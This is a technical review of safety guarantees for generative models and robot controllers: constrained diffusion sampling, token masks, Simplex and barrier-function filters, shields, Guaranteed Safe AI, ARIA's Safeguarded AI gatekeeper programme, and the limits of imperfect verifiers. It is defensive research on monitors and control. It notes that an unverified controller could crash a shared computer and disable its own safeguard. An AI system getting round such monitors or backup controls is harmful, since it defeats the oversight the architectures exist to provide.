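Averaging only the positive part of g, as Zhang and colleagues propose, would stop safe plans from offsetting unsafe ones. But the positive part has a kink at zero, so where the method needs a smooth function they substitute g/(1 + e^(−g)). That function is slightly negative for safe plans, so some offsetting returns. In ten random environments per maze, the price method reduced average total violations from 7.3 and 12.4 without constraints to 0.013 and 0.069, and projection eliminated them.

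### Token masks

For an autoregressive model, a mask removes forbidden tokens before each draw and rescales the remaining probabilities. If the mask permits a token only when at least one valid completion exists after it, then by induction the model never reaches a dead end, and every finished output is valid. The unfinished texts that still have a valid completion are the equivalent of an invariant set. The proof covers only finished outputs, so a program that cuts the text off at a length limit can still return an invalid fragment.

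Masks suit rules that concern one token at a time. If a vision-language-action model encodes speed in 256 bins, a mask can enforce a speed limit by removing the bins above the limit. A rule about where a robot's arm ends up depends on many tokens, so computing the mask requires determining which partial commands can still end safely.

A mask also distorts the distribution, because it removes invalid continuations without reducing the probability of the choices that led to them. Suppose a model sends a robot left around a table with probability 90% and right with probability 10%. On the left, an obstacle blocks all but 1% of the continuations the model would generate, while on the right they are all valid. Valid plans then make up 0.9% + 10% = 10.9% of the model's plans, and only about 8% of those valid plans go left. But the mask permits both first tokens, since each has some valid completion,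 so 90% of the masked plans go left and take routes the model would rarely have generated.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this kind of change. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of an output's new probability divided by its old one. Keeping the valid plans in their original proportions gives a divergence of ln(1/0.109), or about 2.2, the lowest possible for any distribution over valid plans. The mask gives 0.9 × ln 100, or about 4.1. A program can reach the lower value by sampling without a mask and discarding invalid plans, which takes about nine draws per valid plan in this example. This becomes impractical when valid outputs are much rarer.

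### A barrier that tightens

The method of Gadginmath and colleagues gives diffusion and flow models a stepwise proof of the same kind. Let h be a function that is non-negative exactly on the safe set. Because h is usually negative at the starting noise, the method adds a slack s large enough to make h + s non-negative there. The slack then shrinks on a fixed schedule and reaches zero at the last step. The permitted region, where the relaxed barrier h + s is non-negative, therefore contains the noise at the start and equals the safe set at the end. The growing obstacle in SafeDiffuser works in a similar way, but the new proof covers the discrete steps of a real sampler, including its random noise.

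Write H for the value of h + s. The discrete condition is

H(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) · H(now),

where Δt is the step size and α is a positive constant with αΔt ≤ 1. The relaxed barrier may therefore lose at most a fraction αΔt of its value in one step. The proof is a short induction. H is non-negative at the start because the slack was chosen that way. If H is non-negative now, the right-hand side is non-negative, and so is the next H. At the last step the slack is zero, so H equals h and the finished sample is in the safe set. The safe set doesn't have to be convex, and the network can be as inaccurate as it likes.

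To choose the correction, the program first computes where the model's step would land, including the random noise for that step. It predicts the next H from the gradient of h, which is a linear approximation. If the prediction meets the condition, the program leaves the step alone. Otherwise there is a shortfall D, and the smallest correction that removes it is

D · ∇h / ‖∇h‖².

This correction moves the sample along the gradient of h, just far enough to satisfy the constraint. The formula works whenever the gradient is nonzero, but it handles only one constraint. Several constraints on the same variables can conflict, and there may then be no correction that satisfies them all.

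Suppose the rule is x ≤ 1, so h = 1 − x, and sampling starts at x = 3 with ten steps to go. Initially h = −2, so the slack must start at 2. If the slack falls by 0.2 each step, the upper limit on x drops from 3 to 2.8, then 2.6, and so on down to 1. Suppose the model's first step lands at x = 2.9. There h is −1.9 and the slack is 1.8, so their sum, H, is −0.1, which is 0.1 below the required minimum of 0. The gradient is −1, so the correction moves the sample to 2.8.

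If the second step lands at 2.5, the program leaves the sample there because the edge is now at 2.6. The condition limits how fast this margin of 0.1 can shrink. With α = 0.5 (the value in the paper's experiments) and Δt = 0.1, the sample must keep at least 95% of the margin, or 0.095. The edge moves to 2.4 at the third step, so the sample can't go above 2.305. The program would therefore correct a proposal of 2.35, even though it is inside the edge. After ten steps the edge is at 1, and x can't exceed it.

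The program generates the noise itself, so it can use the noise's value when it corrects the step. A drone controller has to choose its action before the gust arrives, so this part of the proof doesn't carry over to physical disturbances.

### How far the corrections move the distribution

Gadginmath and colleagues also state a bound on the KL divergence between the corrected and the original output distributions. If the program changes the model's velocity by u at a step with noise level g, that step contributes ‖u‖²Δt/(2g²). The bound is the expected sum of these contributions. In the example, the first correction moved the sample by 0.1 with Δt = 0.1, so u has size 1. Its contribution is 0.05 at a noise level of 1 but 5 at a noise level of 0.1. The same correction therefore adds much less to the bound early in sampling, when the noise is large. Making the smallest correction at each step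 minimises that step's contribution, but not necessarily the total.

The proof of this bound has a gap. In the proof, each step contributes the KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same spread and different centres, but a correction that depends on the noise does not just shift a Gaussian. Suppose the first step in the example is random and centred on 2.9. The program moves every proposal above 2.8 to exactly 2.8, so more than half of the samples land there. Some samples need a correction at all ten steps, and these finish at exactly 1. The original noisy sampler has zero probability of doing so, which makes the KL divergence infinite even when the stated bound is finite.

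The formula would hold if the program computed each correction before drawing the noise, but then a large draw could push the sample outside the safe region, and the safety guarantee would be lost. The formula is still a reasonable guide to when corrections do the least damage, and the safety theorem doesn't depend on it.

### What the program computes

The safety theorem assumes that every step meets the exact condition, while the program enforces the linear approximation. The two are the same for a linear rule with evenly falling slack, as in the example. For a curved rule, each step has an error, which Gadginmath and colleagues estimate to be of order Δt² without noise and Δt with noise. A sampler takes about 1/Δt steps, so without noise the total error should shrink as the steps get smaller, but with noise these estimates allow it to stay the same size. The paper gives no uniform bound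 on the accumulated violation.

This matters in practice for two reasons. First, the barrier in the paper's image and robot experiments is a tolerance minus a sum of squares, which always curves downwards, so the linear prediction is never too low and usually too high, and its errors always favour violation. Second, the condition repairs violations slowly. When H is negative, the program only has to shrink the violation by a fraction αΔt per step, which is 0.25% with α = 0.5 and Δt = 0.005. Gadginmath and colleagues expect the safety margins built into the condition and the initial slack to absorb the errors, and they report that all their final samples met the constraint.

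The largest experiment required a 50-by-70-pixel patch of a bedroom picture to match a given window, within a squared colour difference of 0.005 per pixel. The researchers generated 500 images with each of four slack schedules. From one fixed starting noise, they also measured the largest linearisation error at any step, which ranged from 5.8 for a schedule that tightened early to 22.7 for one that tightened late. These errors are more than a thousand times the final tolerance. Many of them may occur early, when the slack is still large, but the theorem doesn't explain why the finished images pass.

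In the robot experiment, a simulated arm pushed a T-shaped block for 100 episodes, and the rule limited how jerky each chunk of actions could be. The original model broke the limit 14 times per episode on average, and the corrected one never did. Both had a task reward of 0.92. The correction raised sampling time from 47 to 63 milliseconds. In the remaining experiment, a model generated ten-second trajectories of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and had to follow the system's equations to within a small average error. The paper gives no sample count for this experiment.

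With no failures in 500 images per schedule, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.6% for each of the four schedules, or 0.15% if they are pooled. For the robot, the bound is about 3% of episodes. These are good results for a correction that takes little compute, but they are statistical evidence about particular rules and models, and "100% constraint satisfaction" describes only the samples the researchers drew.

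A program can avoid relying on the approximation by computing h again for the finished sample and rejecting the sample if h is negative. This simple verifier needs no theorem about the earlier steps, but the system needs a fallback for rejected samples.

A sample can also pass this check and still be dangerous if h represents the safety rule poorly. The robot's limit applied to an average over the chunk, so a chunk with one sharp jerk could pass if the other steps were smooth enough. Gadginmath and colleagues also tried image classifiers as barriers for unsafe content, but the classifiers sometimes gave unsafe images high safety scores, and the filter then did nothing.

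### Rules about a decoded output

Many image generators sample a compressed code z and pass it through a second network, the decoder D, to get the picture. A rule about pixels then becomes h(D(z)) ≥ 0. If the program met the exact condition for h(D(z)), the theorem would still apply to the decoded picture. In practice, the linear approximation must also describe the decoder, whose slope can change sharply from one code to the next.

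The decoder may also be unable to produce any picture that obeys the rule. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, which Gadginmath and colleagues tested, the decoder turns a code of 16,384 numbers into 786,432 pixel values, or 48 for each number, so it cannot produce most pixel patterns. When the researchers asked for the same window patch as before, a distinct region appeared in the right place, but it was blurred and had the wrong colours. They attribute this to the decoder, which is not invertible and introduces errors. They suggest retraining it or making a final correction to the pixels.

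The same difficulty arises when a robot policy samples actions but the rule concerns positions. The arm experiment avoided this because its limit on jerkiness applied to the actions themselves. To rule out collisions, the program would need a model that predicts where the actions take the arm, and the guarantee would depend on that model's accuracy.

### From a safe plan to a safe run

A machine still has to carry out a plan, even one that consists of positions. Zhang and colleagues measured violations both in the plan and in the simulated run, using a learned network to turn planned states into actions. For a hopping robot with a speed limit on one joint, projected plans had no violations, but the runs had an average total of 0.29 over ten environments. For a swimming robot, the figures were 0.00 in the plans and 0.61 in the runs. The price method, which has a weaker guarantee, had 0.17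 in the swimmer's plans but only 0.02 in its runs. Part of the reason may be that projection tends to put plans right on the limit, where a small tracking error is enough to cross it. The hopper results fit this explanation less well, because the price method had more violations than projection in both plans and runs.

Giaretta and colleagues compared six methods by whether the executed run violated any constraints. They ran each method 100 times in each setting, using two mazes with added obstacles and a simulated arm that had to avoid pillars and extra barriers.

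| Method | Wide maze | Narrow maze | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Guidance | 4% | 0% | 88% |
| Projection at every step | 22% | 78% | 77% |
| Augmented Lagrangian (a relative of the price method) | 8% | 0% | 22% |
| SafeDiffuser, basic version | 4% | 0% | 37% |
| DiRecT | 97% | 94% | 100% |

Methods with stronger proofs did not reliably perform better in these tests. Guidance, which has no proof, beat projection on the arm, and SafeDiffuser rarely produced a safe run in either maze. The comparison may understate SafeDiffuser's performance, because Giaretta and colleagues adapted it themselves and used the version most prone to stuck waypoints, which can make a path jump in ways a physical ball can't follow. They also gave every method an approximate model of the machine's motion as an extra constraint, to make the plans easier to follow. DiRecT made the best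 use of this constraint, but its plans still led to collisions in 3 of 100 runs in one maze and 6 of 100 in the other.

A proof that a sampled plan satisfies the constraints also covers its execution only if there is a limit on how far the machine strays from the plan. If an arm never strays more than five centimetres, enlarging every obstacle by five centimetres is enough. That limit depends on the motors, the load and the controller, and none of the proofs about sampling establishes it.

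## Proofs for a separate filter around the generator

A safety filter checks the generator's commands many times a second while the machine is moving, so it can correct a plan that goes wrong during execution. The proofs about sampling don't cover this case. The filter's proof is by induction, like the one for token masks. If the machine is inside an invariant set now, and the filter passes on only commands that keep it there, the machine will always stay inside. The proof assumes nothing about the generator, so the guarantee holds even if the generator is badly trained or broken, as long as its commands reach the motors only through the filter.

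For example, suppose a cart is 3 m from a wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s. It can brake or accelerate at up to 1 m/s². The generator proposes accelerating at 1 m/s² for 0.5 s. In that time the cart would cover 1.125 m, leaving it 1.875 m from the wall at a speed of 2.5 m/s. A verifier that checks only the distance to the wall would accept this plan, because the cart doesn't reach the wall during those 0.5 s. But stopping from 2.5 m/s takes 2.5²/2 = 3.125 m, so by then a crash is unavoidable.

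A better check uses the spare distance h = d − v²/2, which is the distance to the wall minus the distance needed to stop. The cart has 1 m to spare now and would be 1.25 m short after the proposed acceleration. Full braking keeps h constant, and any weaker braking lowers it. Since h can't rise while the cart is moving forward, it is lowest at the end of each half-second, so the filter needs to check only that value.

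### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update controllers during operation. It combines an unverified high-performance controller (here, the generator) with a simple safe controller and a decision module that chooses between them. Only the safe controller and the decision module need certification. The machine stays under proper control even if the high-performance controller has bugs (*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2017).

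*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if it meets every constraint now and the safe controller keeps all future states recoverable from there. The recoverable states therefore form an invariant set for that specific controller. If the cart's safe controller brakes at 1 m/s², its recoverable states are those with h ≥ 0. The generator's proposal would lead to h = −1.25, so the decision module switches to full braking.

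If the generator keeps proposing the same acceleration, the module also rejects it at the next two checks. After 1.5 s of braking, the cart is 1.125 m from the wall and moving at 0.5 m/s. The proposal now passes because it would leave 0.25 m to spare. The cart speeds up, and the module has to brake again at the next check. To avoid this lurching, designers also need a rule for when to return control to the generator. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module switches back only if the system is safe and stable.

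Some decision modules check only the current state, not the proposed command. They shrink the recoverable set by the most that the state could change in one step, and switch whenever the machine is outside the smaller set. At 2 m/s, half a second of full acceleration would reduce the cart's spare distance by 2.25 m. The cart has only 1 m to spare, so this module would brake fully even if the generator had proposed gentle braking. The rule is easy to compute but causes more false rejects.

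The recoverable set is often hard to find, so for many systems designers use an ellipsoid they can calculate in advance, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes. The ellipsoid usually leaves out some states the machine could still recover from, so the module switches earlier than it has to. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) notes that later designs used reachability analysis to let the unverified controller run in a much larger set of states.

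### Control barrier functions

A filter based on a control barrier function adjusts the command instead of replacing it. As *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) defines the term, h is a control barrier function if in every state some available action u satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number (or, more generally, α·h can be replaced by any continuous, increasing function of h that is zero at zero). The rate dh/dt depends on u through the model of the motion. As in the sampling method with a tightening barrier, h may lose only a limited fraction of its value at a time. If the condition always holds, h is at least h(0)·e^(−αt) at time t, so a machine that starts with a non-negative h keeps it non-negative.

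For the cart, dh/dt = −v(1 + u), and the condition becomes u ≤ αh/v − 1. With α = 2, h = 1 and v = 2, the upper limit on u is 0. The filter then solves a quadratic program to find the permitted command closest to the proposal. It minimises (u − 1)² subject to u ≤ 0 and the motor's limits of −1 and 1. The answer is 0, so the cart coasts instead of accelerating. If the filter holds this command for half a second, the cart ends up 2 m from the wall at 2 m/s, and it needs all 2 m to stop. From then on the filter permits only full braking, and the cart stops exactly at the wall.

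The distance d would not work as a barrier function here. Its rate of change is −v, which the command u can't alter instantly, so the condition would not restrict u. This is the mathematical reason the check on distance accepted a fatal plan.

A smaller α makes the filter more cautious. With α = 1, it would make the cart brake at 0.5 m/s² straight away. α affects how the cart approaches the wall but not the invariance proof, provided the filter updates its command continuously.

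*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) puts a performance goal into the same program. A second function, a control Lyapunov function, measures how far the system is from its target, such as a chosen cruising speed. The program tries to reduce this function's value, subject to the barrier condition. The paper demonstrates this on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, with actuator limits. If the driver's chosen speed would bring the car too close to the one in front, the barrier takes priority.

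The theorem guarantees that the system stays safe, but not that it reaches its goal. Suppose a robot has to reach a point directly behind a round obstacle. The generator keeps proposing to drive straight ahead, the filter removes the forward motion, and the robot stands still. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points and trajectories that diverge or circle forever.

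*Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (Jung, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with diffusion planners, which may favour routes that the filter can't correct well. The corrected actions can then lead the robot into situations missing from the training data. The paper's method samples the plan and its correction together and gives more weight to pairs that fit together. This makes a usable pair more likely but doesn't guarantee one, so the program still runs an ordinary optimisation step on any infeasible result.

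Engineers can also train a neural network as the barrier function, but the proof holds only if the network meets the barrier condition in every state.

### Reachability checks and predictive filters

The cart's stopping distance has a simple formula. For a more complicated machine, a program can calculate a plan's reachable set, which is every state the machine could be in at each moment, given stated ranges for errors and disturbances. The filter rejects the plan if this set touches an obstacle. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the check also covers where other vehicles could go, and the system switches to a safety controller if the sets overlap.

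Suppose the cart's sensor measures distance to within 0.1 m and its brakes deliver between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s². If the cart coasts for half a second and then brakes fully, the calculated stopping point lies anywhere from 0.28 m in front of the wall to 0.32 m beyond it. The filter therefore rejects coasting. If the cart brakes immediately, it stops at least 0.68 m short in every case. Programs often enclose the exact reachable set in a larger, simpler shape to save time. This can produce false rejects but no false accepts, as long as the shape contains every reachable state.

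A predictive filter uses such checks to make sure the machine always has a verified way to stop. At each step, the filter adds a stopping manoeuvre after the proposed command and checks the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the machine executes the command and the filter stores the manoeuvre. If not, the machine carries out the next part of the stored manoeuvre.

The cart might start with a stored plan to brake fully and stop 1 m short. The program tests half a second of acceleration followed by full braking, finds that it ends in a crash, and applies the first half-second of the stored plan instead. By induction, the cart never runs out of verified plans. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such a design does not require verifying the backup controller in advance, because the program checks each manoeuvre before relying on it. Some predictive filters also search for the nearest acceptable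 command, which for the cart is again 0.

The manoeuvre has to end in a state where the machine can safely remain. Stopping works for a cart in front of a wall, but not for a car on a railway crossing or an aeroplane in the air. A stored plan also goes out of date if a person steps into the stopping path after the check, unless the check covered everywhere the person could reach.

### Shields for discrete systems

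If a system has finitely many states, a program can find the invariant set. It first deletes every state that breaks the rule. It then deletes each state in which every available action might lead to a deleted one, and repeats this step until there are no more states to delete. The remaining states form the largest invariant set. A shield is a filter that permits only actions certain to lead to one of these states. The token masks that never lead to a dead end apply the same idea to text.

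To build a shield for the cart, an engineer could divide distance into steps of 0.25 m, speed into steps of 0.5 m/s and time into steps of 0.5 s. The grid must not underestimate how far the real cart travels, so the engineer could assume that the cart moves for the whole time step at the higher of its starting and final speeds. On this grid, braking from the initial state takes the cart to 2 m, 1.25 m, 0.75 m and finally a stop at 0.5 m. Coasting for one step first leads to a crash, so the shield permits only braking. The real cart could coast for half a second and still stop in time, but the grid is too coarse to show this. With steps of 1 m, 2 m/s and 2 s, the shield would treat a crash as unavoidable even from the initial state, because the calculated braking distance would be 4 m.

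Finer grids solve this problem but need far more states. A robot arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, and 100 values for each would give 10²⁴ states. Shields are therefore most practical for small systems, or for high-level decisions such as which room a robot may enter.

*Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* proposes a supervisor for systems with random behaviour. An unverified controller performs the whole task, and the supervisor passes or blocks each of its commands. Unlike Simplex, this design doesn't require a second controller that can do the task.

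### What the proofs assume

All these guarantees depend on their premises. In the original run, the barrier filter lets the cart coast for half a second and then brakes fully. Each row of the table below changes one premise and gives the speed at which the cart (or its load) hits the wall.

| Premise | What goes wrong | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | The floor is wet and the brakes deliver only 0.8 m/s² | 0.89 m/s |
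| State estimate | The wall is 2.8 m away instead of 3 m | 0.63 m/s |
| Specification | A ladder sticks out 0.3 m in front, but the rule covers only the cart | 0.77 m/s |
| Actuator authority | A second rule limits braking to 0.5 m/s² so that the load doesn't tip over | 1.41 m/s |
| Timing | The filter misses one cycle and the cart coasts for another half-second | 1.41 m/s |
| Safe start | The filter comes on only after the generator has accelerated for half a second | 1.58 m/s |
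| Working fallback | The brakes don't respond | 2.00 m/s |

Designers can allow for an error in the model or the measurement if they know how large it can get. A filter that subtracts 0.2 m from the measured distance would have braked the cart at 0.18 m/s² instead of letting it coast, and the cart would have stopped in time. A filter designed for brakes of 0.8 m/s² would have commanded braking at 0.38 m/s². These margins reduce performance somewhat on every run, even when the measurements are perfect.

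Without such a margin, a disturbance weakens the guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the machine still stays inside a somewhat larger set. If a disturbance can lower h by at most w per second beyond what the model predicts, h can fall no lower than −w/α. This bound requires actuators strong enough to raise h. The cart's brakes can't do that, because full braking only keeps h constant. For the same reason, the filter can't bring h back to zero if the cart starts with a negative h.

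Actuator limits can also leave the quadratic program without a solution. Once the cart has no distance to spare, the barrier condition requires braking at 1 m/s², but the rule about the load limits braking to 0.5 m/s². Stopping from 2 m/s at that lower rate takes 4 m, so a cart that has to protect its load is already too close to the wall. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test for such conflicts in advance in linear systems with linear safety rules. The method can certify a region in which a solution always exists.

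Timing errors can arise even when every component works as designed. With α = 4, the barrier condition initially permits the full acceleration of 1 m/s². This is safe if the filter recalculates continuously, because the limit tightens as soon as h starts to fall. But if the filter holds the command for half a second, the crash becomes unavoidable. Designers therefore need a discrete version of the proof for the machine's actual update rate. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* adds that the Simplex guarantee is valid only if the safety controller and the decision module run in every control cycle.

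The safety controller and the decision module may fail to run if they share a computer with the unverified controller. *S3A* (2012) points out that the operating system and other shared software must then also behave correctly. An unverified controller that crashes the computer could disable its own safeguard. *S3A* moves both to a separate chip, which removes this shared point of failure.

The specification is harder to protect, because the proof doesn't reveal when a hazard is missing from it, and other moving machines add to the difficulty. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* uses contracts in which each component guarantees certain behaviour, assuming its neighbours keep their own guarantees. A cart could then follow another cart closely if the one in front guaranteed never to brake harder than 1 m/s², but a pedestrian gives no such guarantee.

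The proof doesn't depend on the generator, but the generator affects how much a false premise matters. A filter that makes the smallest possible correction lets an unsafe generator drive the machine to the edge of the invariant set, where there is no margin for error. If the generator had braked fully from the start, the cart would have stopped 0.8 m short of the wall, even with the wall at 2.8 m.

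### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of guarantee to AI in general, including systems more capable than people. The design has a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. In the cart example, the equations of motion are the world model and "never touch the wall" is the specification. The AI can remain a black box, because the guarantee may concern only its outputs.

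The proposal includes a kind of Simplex architecture, in which a monitor checks during operation whether observations still agree with the world model, and a trusted backup system takes over if they don't. Dalrymple and colleagues note that simply switching off a self-driving car's controller on the road would be dangerous, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe state. They also suggest verifying behaviour only for a limited period, after which the AI must pass verification again or hand over control.

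The paper ranks possible world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a black-box simulator, through models that experts have fully audited, to models proven to follow from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a formal description of everything people want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to check. For a strong guarantee, the verifier must at least bound the remaining risk using a finite amount of computation.

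Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the paper, has proposed a probabilistic version. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, a neural network learns to sample from the theories that could explain the data, in proportion to how probable each theory is. A guardrail could then estimate the chance of harm under these theories and block any action whose risk exceeds a set limit. Suppose the network assigns a 90% probability to a dry floor and 10% to a wet one. Coasting before braking causes a crash only on the wet floor, so its estimated risk is 10%, and a guardrail with a 1% limit would block it. The guardrail would allow braking at once, which is safe on both floors.

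This approach accounts for uncertainty that a single model would leave out, but it gives a weaker guarantee than a barrier proof. The network should approach the correct probabilities with more training, but its current error remains unknown. The estimate can also be far too low if none of the theories describes the real situation, for example because the floor slopes towards the wall.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

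The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, set up a programme to develop these ideas. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) described the programme's central component as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would model the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. Frontier AI models would help write the world models, search for proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify. A separate, formally verified program would check the proofs. The programme aimed to demonstrate the whole design in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, and to persuade scientists and governments that powerful AI could operate within such safeguards.

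The programme has since changed direction. In November 2025 it cancelled the selection of a team for its machine-learning work. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. The programme also dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

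*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, states that £18 million has moved from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also describes a timely international consensus on gatekeepers as less likely than before. The applications now start with cybersecurity, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. One possible application keeps the original architecture, with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller whose combined behaviour is certified. ARIA's *Funded projects* page gives the total budget as £59 million and lists an open call for cybersecurity projects.

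With these changes, the programme has dropped the dedicated machine-learning effort and the follow-on physical applications that would have tested the gatekeeper design most directly. ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress, so they don't show that the design failed.

### Is there an adequate world model?

The main objection is that nobody can write a world model or specification good enough for the most serious risks. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so about 80%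 would remain even if the software were perfect.

The gap is much wider in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, among other applications, guaranteeing that a DNA or RNA sequence has an acceptably low risk of harmful use. Dickson replies that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating a human body, with its roughly 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Simulating a body would also require detailed measurements of it, and a project that mapped a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the biological knowledge that such proposals need is about a thousand years of progress away.

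Defenders reply that many useful guarantees are narrower. A synthesiser that provably refuses a fixed list of known pathogens needs a reliable way to compare sequences, not a model of the human body. This answers the objection for known pathogens but not for new ones, which are the harder part of the risk. Martinez Suñe adds that the approach doesn't need a failure rate of zero, because a specification can set a maximum probability of harm. That makes the goal more realistic, but the calculated probability still depends on the world model.

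Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε, a plan proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, this bound is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for 1,000. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which the formula takes as given.

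A model can also represent uncertainty without probabilities by allowing a range of behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people this way, and the proof must then cover everything a person might do. This avoids predicting human psychology, but a range wide enough to be correct may be too wide to be useful. If the cart's designers assume only that its brakes deliver between 0.1 and 1 m/s², the cart must go no faster than 0.77 m/s when it is 3 m from the wall. A critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could build such a range for human psychology, or write a specification that forbids an AI from exploiting it. For a chatbot, a range that included every possible human reaction might rule out almost every answer.

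They also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must have a fairly accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This is a reasonable argument that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that people could inspect them. Planning is also less demanding than proof, because an attacker needs to find only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover every route.

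Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. Testing, for instance, assumes that future situations will resemble the tests. The reply is correct, and explicit assumptions help because engineers can measure a cart's brakes and reject a proof that relies on the wrong value. But a formal model may not always be the best use of limited effort, since a proof based on poor assumptions may add little to what testing has already shown.

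Learned world models could narrow the gap. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for models that learn from data and also build a simplified version that a program can verify, with a measurable error between the two. A reliable limit on that error would work like the cart's 0.2 m margin. But *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a system safe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions.

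The cart's proof is valid only while the brakes deliver 1 m/s², and a monitor that measures the braking can detect when the proof no longer applies. One critic of the proposal, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls monitoring for anomalies an excellent idea but argues that it would be pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee. The critic misreads the guarantee, which holds only under the proof's assumptions.

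The two sides agree most about software. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write formally verified tools, though not as a replacement for other safety work. It is easier to prove things about software because engineers designed both the programs and the rules by which computers execute them, so a mathematical model can closely match the real system. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even aboard a crewed helicopter. The proofs still rest on assumptions about the hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting its physical properties.

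## Statistical guarantees for verifiers that make errors

The proof for a safety filter holds only if the filter's check is always right. Many verifiers are sometimes wrong because they are neural networks trained to tell safe plans from unsafe ones, or sets of tests that miss some cases. Engineers can still quantify how often such a verifier lets a dangerous output through, but this rate depends on the generator as well as the verifier.

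### The unsafe share of accepted outputs

Let p be the share of the generator's outputs that are unsafe, m the false-accept rate (the share of unsafe outputs that the verifier accepts) and s the share of safe outputs that it accepts. Of all outputs, a fraction pm are unsafe and pass, while (1 − p)s are safe and pass. The unsafe share among accepted outputs is therefore

pm / (pm + (1 − p)s).

A verifier with m = 1% and s = 90% passes 1% of unsafe outputs and 90% of safe ones. If 20% of the generator's outputs are unsafe, then 0.2% of all outputs are unsafe and pass, and 72% are safe and pass, so about 0.28% of accepted outputs are unsafe. If 80% are unsafe, then 0.8% of all outputs are unsafe and pass, and 18% are safe and pass, so the unsafe share rises to about 4.3%. This share is about 15 times higher with the weaker generator, even though the verifier is equally accurate in both cases.

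The verifier multiplies the odds that an output is unsafe by m/s, which here is 1/90. Meeting the earlier target of one violation in 3.6 million plans would still require a generator that breaks the rule only about once in 40,000 plans.

### Resampling until something passes

If a system keeps drawing new samples after each rejection, and every draw has the same p, m and s, the output that passes is equally likely to be unsafe whether it was the first draw or the fiftieth. However, resampling makes the system carry out more unsafe plans overall. With p = 80%, a system that draws once and brakes after a rejection carries out an unsafe plan in 0.8% of cases, while one that keeps drawing until something passes does so in 4.3%.

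The unsafe share can rise with the number of attempts if some scenes are harder than others. Suppose p is 20% in half of all scenes and 80% in the other half. With one draw per scene, about 1.1% of accepted plans are unsafe. With unlimited draws, about 2.3% are, because most of the extra attempts go to the hard scenes.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programs written by language models. They generated at least 200 solutions per task in one benchmark and 50 in another. The benchmarks' original tests acted as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests determined which of the accepted programs were correct. Among the programs that passed the original tests, a higher share of those from weaker models were wrong. For some of these models, even unlimited resampling could not match the accuracy of a single attempt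 by the stronger GPT-4o. The formula predicts part of this gap, because weaker models have a higher p. The researchers also think weak models write fragile code that happens to satisfy incomplete tests, which would raise m.

They then counted each correct program as a gain of 1 and each accepted wrong one as a loss of 4. The best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with no penalty for the extra attempts themselves. With a large enough loss, the best number was zero. The effect was much weaker for some model families than for others, and they found no clear reason why. It also came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

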